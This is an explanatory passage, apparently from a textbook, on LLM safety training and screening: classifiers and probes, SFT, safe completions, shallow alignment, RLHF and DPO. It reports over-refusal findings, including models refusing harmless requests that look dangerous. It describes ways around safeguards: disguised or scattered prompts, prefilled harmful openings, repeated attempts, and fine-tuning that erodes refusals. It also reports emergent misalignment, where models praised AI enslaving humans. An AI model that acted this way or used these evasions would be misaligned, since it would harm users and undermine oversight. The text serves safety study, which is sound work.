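Further testing revealed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a request through a long and mostly harmless prompt, or have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. The resulting answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Disguises of this general kind also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one disguise and 32.3 percent under another.

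The researchers therefore used a single classifier that reads the growing answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50 percent more compute, so they split the job into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute, checks all traffic, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second one that uses more. Because the first classifier refuses nothing by itself, it can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users.

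In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The model produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Because the probe uses the model's internals, Ball and colleagues' main theorem, which covers filters without such access, does not apply to the system. During a month of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

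| System | Computing cost, as a share of the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The reduction in computation is large and clear, although the 3.5 percent is a share of the computation the older classifiers used, not of the model's. The gain in security is less certain. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none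 would be about 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

All of these classifiers screen only for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their low refusal rates are weak evidence of how a screen for insults or scams would perform, because ordinary conversation contains far more text that resembles an insult than text that resembles a weapons protocol.

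Reading the answer also doesn't help every classifier. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their material using written instructions. It found 91.7 percent of the harmful labels on prompts but only 47.9 percent of those on answers, and most of its alarms on answers were false. It often wrongly flagged educational explanations and safety advice, which mention harmful things for good reasons. Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned five classifiers on about 30,000 exchanges, and all five did better with both the prompt and the answer than with the prompt alone. The best reached a recall of 87.6 percent, and 74.9 percent of its alarms were correct. These results suggest that answers contain more information than prompts but that a classifier needs training to use it.

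A trained classifier may not need the whole answer to detect harm. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers read only the first 30 percent of each answer and still reached roughly 85 to 95 percent of their full-answer score on a combined measure of precision and recall. A developer could therefore stop many harmful answers early, but the user may already have seen the beginning unless the software holds it back.

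### Repeated attempts and account limits

A low failure rate protects much less well against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a screen misses a harmful request 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Making the screen ten times better only means that the attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

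Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same prompt again achieves nothing if the classifier always gives it the same score, and rewordings of one idea tend to fail for the same reason. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may improve, in which case the calculation underestimates the risk.

A developer can reduce the risk without improving the classifier by limiting the number of attempts. If the service suspends an account after five flagged requests, the attacker's chance of success before suspension is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. Making 100 attempts would take 20 accounts, and the developer can make new accounts slow or expensive to open.

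Monitoring works because attackers collect many more flags than ordinary users. If the screen misses 1 percent of harmful prompts, an attacker collects 99 flags on average before the first success. If each harmless request has a 0.05 percent chance of being flagged, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 of them has a 39 percent chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. The developer can therefore ignore a single flag and investigate a series of them.

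The comparison is less favorable for people whose work resembles misuse. If each of a toxicologist's questions has a 1 percent chance of being flagged, 1,000 questions will produce about ten flags, enough to suspend the account twice. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Such users need human review or verified access, which is one use of the access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommend.

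An account's history also helps with requests split across conversations, because a reviewer can see the parts together. But the developer has to store and examine what all users write, though the great majority have done nothing wrong. Monitoring fails if someone spreads the parts over several accounts or companies, and a person running an open-weight model on a private computer has no account for the developer to suspend.

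## Supervised fine-tuning on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights, so its effect stays with the model wherever it runs, unlike that of prompt screening. A small number of example answers can change a model's behavior a great deal. But SFT reduces harmful answers only indirectly, and much of its effect may be on the first few words of an answer, where later training can easily undo it.

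### From written examples to changed weights

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model finds the example answer. For one request and its example answer, the loss is

loss = −[log p(token 1 | request) + log p(token 2 | request, token 1) + …]

Suppose an example refusal has three tokens, and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 2.63. It would be zero only if the model gave every token a probability of 1. Most of the loss comes from the first token, because the model rarely starts a refusal but usually finishes one it has started.

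In each training step, software takes a small batch of examples and joins each request to its written answer. The model predicts each token of the answer from the request and the written tokens before it, even where it would have chosen different tokens itself. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the batch's average loss. Training usually goes through the whole set of examples a few times.

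Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the developer chooses the text. Usually only the answer tokens count toward the loss, because the model needs to learn to answer requests rather than write them.

### Why a good example says little about bad answers

The loss is computed only on the tokens of the example answer. As a simplified example of how this affects a harmful answer, suppose a model has three possible answers to a request: A is good, B is harmful, and C is harmless but not very useful. The developer trains on A until its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probabilities of B and C each fall by half.

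| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (good, used as the example) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B (harmful) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C (harmless) | 0.3 | 0.15 |

B and C have each lost half their probability. B fell only because the three probabilities must add up to 1, and nothing in the example singles it out as the answer to avoid. The model still gives B, the harmful answer, a quarter of the time. To bring B down to 0.01 in this way, the developer would have to raise A to 0.984.

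In a real network, the probabilities of the other answers don't shrink exactly in proportion. All answers depend on the same weights, so B's probability may fall faster or slower than C's, and an answer that resembles A may become more likely too. The shared weights also make SFT useful, because training on one request changes the model's answers to requests the developer never wrote down.

### Eighty answers

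An early experiment by Solaiman and Dennison (2021), *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, showed that a few examples can have a broad effect. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, injustice and relationships, and wrote a position on each. For example, their position on human characteristics was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

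They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and the other ten covered topics on which the model had done badly. They trained the largest model on the examples twice in batches of four, so its weights changed only 40 times.

The researchers also fine-tuned control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. At the largest size, the average toxicity score was highest for the original model, lower for the control, and lowest for the model trained on the 80 answers. Good writing alone therefore helped somewhat, but the content of the answers mattered more. Human raters who did not know which model had written a text judged that the models trained on the answers followed the chosen positions more closely, and the improvement was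 greatest in the largest models.

The test had 40 questions, and 34 of them had no close counterpart in the training data. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on similar text from pretraining. If so, the examples mostly showed it which of its existing ways of answering to use. The model lost little general ability. Twelve of 18 test scores were within 1 percent of the original and the rest within 3 percent, though two-thirds of them went down.

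The PALMS experiment covered only U.S. English, and the training introduced some new biases. When the models completed sentences about women, the most common descriptions changed from slurs and body parts to personality traits, but one of these was "Tomboy". The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen examples can change a model's default tone. Nobody tried to make the trained models misbehave, though, so it gives no evidence that the change would hold if someone did.

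### Training written rules into the weights

With 80 examples, the model has to infer the developer's rules from the answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argued that this indirect method is inefficient and leaves the boundaries between cases unclear. OpenAI instead taught the rules directly to its o-series reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

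OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each test request, software puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to them, followed by an answer. Another model with access to the rules filters out poor results. The software then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so it learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. In the notation used for prompts, the goal is

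p(reasoning, answer | request, new weights) ≈ p(reasoning, answer | rules, request, old weights)

Researchers call this context distillation because it moves the effect of a prompt into the weights. The developer no longer has to include the rules in every conversation, and nobody can remove them by deleting a system prompt. But changing a rule means generating new examples and training again. The method needs no human-written answers, though it requires a model that can already apply the rules when they are in its prompt.

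In one published example, a user disguises a request for help in hiding from the police. In its chain of thought, the model works out what the user is asking for, finds the relevant rule and concludes that it should refuse. OpenAI reported that o1, the first model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that looked dangerous. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because o1 also went through reinforcement learning and the other models differed from it in many ways besides their safety training.

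Other researchers have since used the method to pass safe reasoning from one model to another. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger reasoning model (the teacher) writes chains of thought and answers, and a weaker model learns to imitate them. Larger teachers generally wrote safer example responses.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

Early safety examples mostly taught the model either to answer in full or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed a weakness of this approach with two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 answered one in full because it read like an engineering exercise, and refused the other because its wording sounded more suspicious. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, although the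 information was equally dangerous in both cases.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the SFT examples so that the model would choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. For sensitive requests, it gives a "safe completion", with general information but no details that someone could act on. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. If asked how car thieves work, for example, it can give a broad overview of common methods. Given the engineering version of the ignition request, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for equipment suppliers.

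To measure the effect, the team trained two otherwise matching models, one on refusals and one on safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could have a good or bad purpose, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

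Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, provide a better check. On a sample of prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained on refusals. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. However, the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning stage, which they say produces most of the method's effect, so these results reflect the whole approach and not the SFT examples alone.

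The idea has spread beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses SFT and RLHF to teach models to give explanations and safer alternatives, largely because bare refusals have proved brittle.

### Gains that depend on the model and the examples

The same set of examples can make one model much safer and barely affect another. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on three public sets of safety examples, all with written-out reasoning. They tested safety with AttaQ, a set of provocative questions whose answers another model scores from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which measures the share of risky requests a model refuses. They tested reasoning with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a mathematics contest.

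| Model and training examples | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| With STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| With R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| With SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
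| With R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| With SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |

STAR-1, which has only about 1,000 examples, doubled the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score with little effect on its reasoning. SafeChain is larger, but it made Qwen3-8B less safe and worse at reasoning. Jia and colleagues attribute this to noisier and less strictly filtered examples. The comparison also reflects different amounts of training, because the researchers went through STAR-1 five times and the other two sets once. They had found that longer training on those two damaged reasoning even more.

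STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, an IBM model with a different design, by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but the DeepSeek model ended up ahead of it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples matters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and the DeepSeek model in the table had already learned from R1's output. They also found that the examples were more probable under the DeepSeek model than under Granite, which supports this explanation. A developer therefore can't assume that examples that worked on one model will work on another.

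Safety examples may also fail to cover all the ways a model can answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, can answer directly or reason first. With the same weights, it scored 0.90 on questions about deception when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first.

The evidence on lost reasoning ability is mixed. Jia and colleagues propose that SFT lowers a model's uncertainty about its next step too much, so it explores fewer solutions. They measured uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction. On mathematics problems, SFT on STAR-1 lowered it from 3.12 to 2.73. Yet the model's mathematics score rose slightly, so lower uncertainty did not cause a visible loss in that case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes from the wider evidence that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one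 must reduce the other. The losses in the table fit that advice, since they ranged from nothing to 14 percentage points depending on the examples.

### Refusing too much and too little

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal. As in training on conflicting instructions, a model can learn to refuse at a single suspicious word, so developers add harmless requests with full answers to the training data. But a model with good average results can still do badly on particular requests. For example, a model that always refuses 99 harmful requests and always answers the hundredth has an average refusal rate of 99 percent.

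Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, tried to prevent this by setting limits for each request separately:

p(refusal | request) ≥ an upper target, for every harmful request in the training data

p(refusal | request) ≤ a lower target, for every harmless request in the training data

The training software gives each example its own weight in the loss and increases that weight for as long as the example breaks its limit. Some limits may be impossible to meet together, so the software can relax them with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. In tests on small models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. The limits apply only to requests in the training data, so they don't cover types of requests the developer never thought of.

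In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem of coverage by leaving harmful requests out of the training data. They trained a Llama 3 model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". They also disturbed the model's internal activations during training, so this was a stronger intervention than ordinary SFT. The share of harmful requests that the model handled wrongly fell from 6.9 to 2.6 percent. The model refused almost no ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 97.3 percent of harmless requests written to look dangerous. Le and colleagues count this as an improvement on an earlier method, which refused 99.6 percent, but both figures are close to complete failure. The result shows that a model can rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests and still rely on superficial signs of danger.

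### Safety in the first few tokens

A refusal usually begins with one of a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on 330 harmful requests, and 96.1 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The base model had evidently learned in pretraining to follow such an apology with a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to open with the apology.

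To test whether training had produced this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Training that lowers only the probability of a harmful answer's first token can make a model look completely safe, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose training lowers the first token's probability to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and an ordinary test will almost never find it. But if anything leads the model to begin with that token, the rest of the harmful answer follows nine times out of ten. In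 Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama 2 chat model gave a harmful answer in 42.1 percent of cases when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and in 57.0 percent when the first 40 were.

Example answers encourage this shortcut because nobody naturally writes one that begins to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. The loss also encourages it, because training pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. For the three-token refusal above, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the pushes are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first token gets most of the training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if a model reliably continues what it has started, later tokens contribute little to the training signal under both SFT and DPO.

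Qi and colleagues wrote unnatural examples to train a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. After this training, the model gave a harmful answer in 2.8 percent of cases when its response was started with five harmful tokens, and in 4.5 percent when it was started with 40. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

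Later work suggests that shallow training is common but avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages and suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its model writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision, and the effect of training was spread across that assessment rather than concentrated in the opening tokens.

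Shallow training would also leave most of what the model knows in place. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which training after the base-model stage changed the internal signal for refusal but kept the model's representations of knowledge. Other studies it cites traced most of the effect of safety training to a small share of a model's neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against overinterpreting such findings, which come from selected models and settings. They show that some refusal behavior can be separated from the rest of the model, but not that fine-tuning changes only style. Still, they help explain why fine-tuning safeguards are easier to undo than data filtering.

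### What later fine-tuning undoes

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, which can weaken its safety training. Harmful examples do more damage, but *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) first showed that the training can weaken even if all the new examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues later measured the effect for three ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

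| Later training | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | Gemma 1.1, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The damage depended on both the task and the model. Summarizing conversations was the most harmful task for Llama but had almost no effect on Gemma. Meta and Google had used both SFT and preference learning on these models, so the problem isn't specific to either kind of training. A likely reason is that answers to harmless requests never begin with a refusal. Training on them makes the model more likely to open with a direct answer, and if its safety depends on those opening tokens, that safety is lost.

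Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of an answer. They multiplied the training signal for each token by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. Once a token is 2.7 times as probable, the factor is about 0.24 for the second to fifth tokens and about 0.95 for later ones. With this constraint, Llama's harmful compliance after training on the three tasks stayed between 2.0 and 3.2 percent. Performance on the new tasks was usually almost as good as without the constraint, although Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7.

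The constraint also worked well when the new examples were deliberately harmful. This suggests that a company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use it to protect its models with little downside. The constraint doesn't protect open-weight models, because their users can leave it out.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

In PALMS, training on good answers about a few topics improved answers on others. Training on bad answers can likewise make answers on other topics worse. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice to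 people with everyday problems. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The share was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the erosion of refusals because the model trained on insecure code still usually refused openly harmful requests. Models that the team had trained to comply with such requests did so, but did not become broadly hostile.

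Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content. Code with a hidden flaw looks like the work of someone who wants to harm the user, and training on it makes the model more likely to behave like such a person in other ways.

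They got a similar result with a version of context distillation, the method behind deliberative alignment. They told a model in its system prompt to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists. Unlike the lists in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, these still contained numbers with bad associations. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. Context distillation can therefore train the effects of a bad prompt into the weights as well as those of a good one, and a developer who tests only in an unrelated format may miss the misalignment.

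Betley and colleagues also trained a base model on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the corresponding chat model, so earlier safety training does not cause the broader misalignment. However, they had to put the questions inside program code to get usable answers from the base model. Stopping training early was not a simple solution, because the model's skill at the narrow task and its broader misalignment did not develop in separate stages.

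Emergent misalignment also affects answers to some questions much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, they could use the model's internal activations on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones would be affected. If that holds for larger models, a developer could use these predictions to decide which questions to test most carefully after training on a new set of examples.

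## Learning from comparisons between answers

An example answer shows a model what to imitate but doesn't identify the answers to avoid. Preference learning adds that information. A labeler reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then aims to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Because the method only shifts probabilities, harmful answers would remain possible even if training worked perfectly, and their probability would still depend on the prompt.

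### From a labeler's choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks how to get even with a neighbor. Answer A suggests a calm conversation, answer B suggests damaging the neighbor's car, and a labeler prefers A. This choice covers only two answers to one request, but reinforcement learning requires a score for any answer the model might write. RLHF therefore starts by training a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

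Most methods connect rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. A gap of 0 means that labelers are equally likely to prefer either answer, a gap of 1 means that they prefer A 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 means that they prefer A 95 percent of the time.

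For each pair, the reward model's loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. Training therefore corrects the model most on pairs where it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons and takes far less work than judging each pair separately. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings it was trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6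 percent. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the next stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers. Without a limit, training could push the model toward strange text that scores well only because it is unlike anything the labelers judged. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT:

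maximize: average reward − β × average of log[p_new(answer | prompt) / p_start(answer | prompt)]

Both averages are over answers written by the new model. The second average, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the new model is identical to the starting one and grows as the two models' outputs diverge. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

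This objective has an exact solution:

p_new(answer | prompt) = p_start(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training shifts the starting probabilities toward answers with higher rewards.

With only two possible answers, the calculation is short. Suppose the harmful answer has a starting probability of 0.10 and a reward 3 below that of the safe one. Setting the safe answer's reward to 0 and β to 1 gives

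p_new(harmful) = 0.10 × e⁻³ / (0.10 × e⁻³ + 0.90) ≈ 0.0055

A different prompt could make the harmful answer much more likely from the start. The table compares the two cases, with the same reward gap in every row.

| Starting probability of the harmful answer | β | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.55% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 2.2% |

With β at 1, the same training divides the odds of the harmful answer by e³, or about 20, for both prompts. The harmful answer's probability is then about 1 in 180 for one prompt and almost 1 in 3 for the other. Halving β raises the divisor to about 400. A finite reward gap can't reduce a positive probability to zero.

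Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument also works by multiplying odds. In the worked example, each hostile sentence doubled the odds of bad behavior, so five would more than cancel a factor of 20, and nine a factor of 400.

This calculation simplifies real training in two ways. A reward model also reads the prompt, so the gap may grow or shrink when the prompt changes. Training also rarely reaches the exact solution, as Cherednichenko and Klypa point out in *Suan* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings with β around 0.01 to 0.02, while values of 0 and 2 both did badly. With β at 0.02, the formula would turn a reward gap of 1 into a factor of e⁵⁰, which would eliminate almost all variety. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than it predicts the final probabilities.

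### What a comparison adds to an example

The three-answer example used for supervised fine-tuning shows the difference. Suppose comparisons among the same answers instead produce rewards of 0 for A, −3 for B and −1 for C, which is less useful than A. With β = 1, the tilting formula gives the values in the last column.

| Answer | Before | After SFT on A | After preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
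| A (good) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B (harmful) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| C (harmless) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

A ends at the same probability either way, but B is less than a third as likely as after SFT. The harmless answer becomes slightly more likely, because the probability that B loses must go to other answers.

Comparisons also have practical advantages. Labelers usually judge answers that a model wrote, so the data covers mistakes that models actually make. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert answers.

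A comparison shows only which of two answers is better. If both are harmful, choosing the milder one rewards a harmful answer. A developer can avoid this by also asking labelers whether each answer is safe.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is complicated to run, because it involves training several models and generating new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

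reward = β × log[p_new(answer | prompt) / p_start(answer | prompt)] + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(β × log[p_new(chosen) / p_start(chosen)] − β × log[p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a reward gap into a probability. All probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The reward now comes from the language model itself and measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty is still present, implicit in the comparison with the starting model.

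Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 1, the expression inside σ is log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training can still reduce the loss substantially by moving the probabilities much further.

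Each DPO training step pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the implied rewards rank wrongly. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and short dialogue, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

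The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, which is a weakness. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.22, the same as when the chosen answer became twice as likely. But now both answers have lost probability to answers that no labeler compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

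### InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the instruction

InstructGPT made preference learning famous because people liked its answers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

However, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when both were prompted to be respectful, and it was more toxic when both were prompted to be biased. Ouyang and colleagues had the largest version of each model continue 5,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled to include many toxic ones, and scored the results with Perspective API. The table shows the average scores, where higher is more toxic.

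| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was 16 percent less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and 40 percent more toxic when asked to be biased. It had become better at following instructions, whether good or bad.

The labeling rules help explain this. Preference learning reduces only what labelers mark down, and during training these labelers had instructions to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT offers advice.

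### Feedback from written principles

Adding harmlessness to the labelers' instructions created a different problem, evasiveness. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments about harm with those of a language model, guided by around ten written principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often answered harmful requests. In the first stage, the model criticized its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it, a process that could be repeated several times. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, the model originally recommended an app, but its rewritten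 answer explained that breaking in would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The team then used the rewritten answers for SFT.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The team combined these choices with human judgments of helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. They used no human labels for harm, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels.

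Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human feedback at the same level of helpfulness. They had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the test favored what the method was designed to produce. But the test showed that a model's judgments could replace human ones for this purpose. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect and change than thousands of individual choices.

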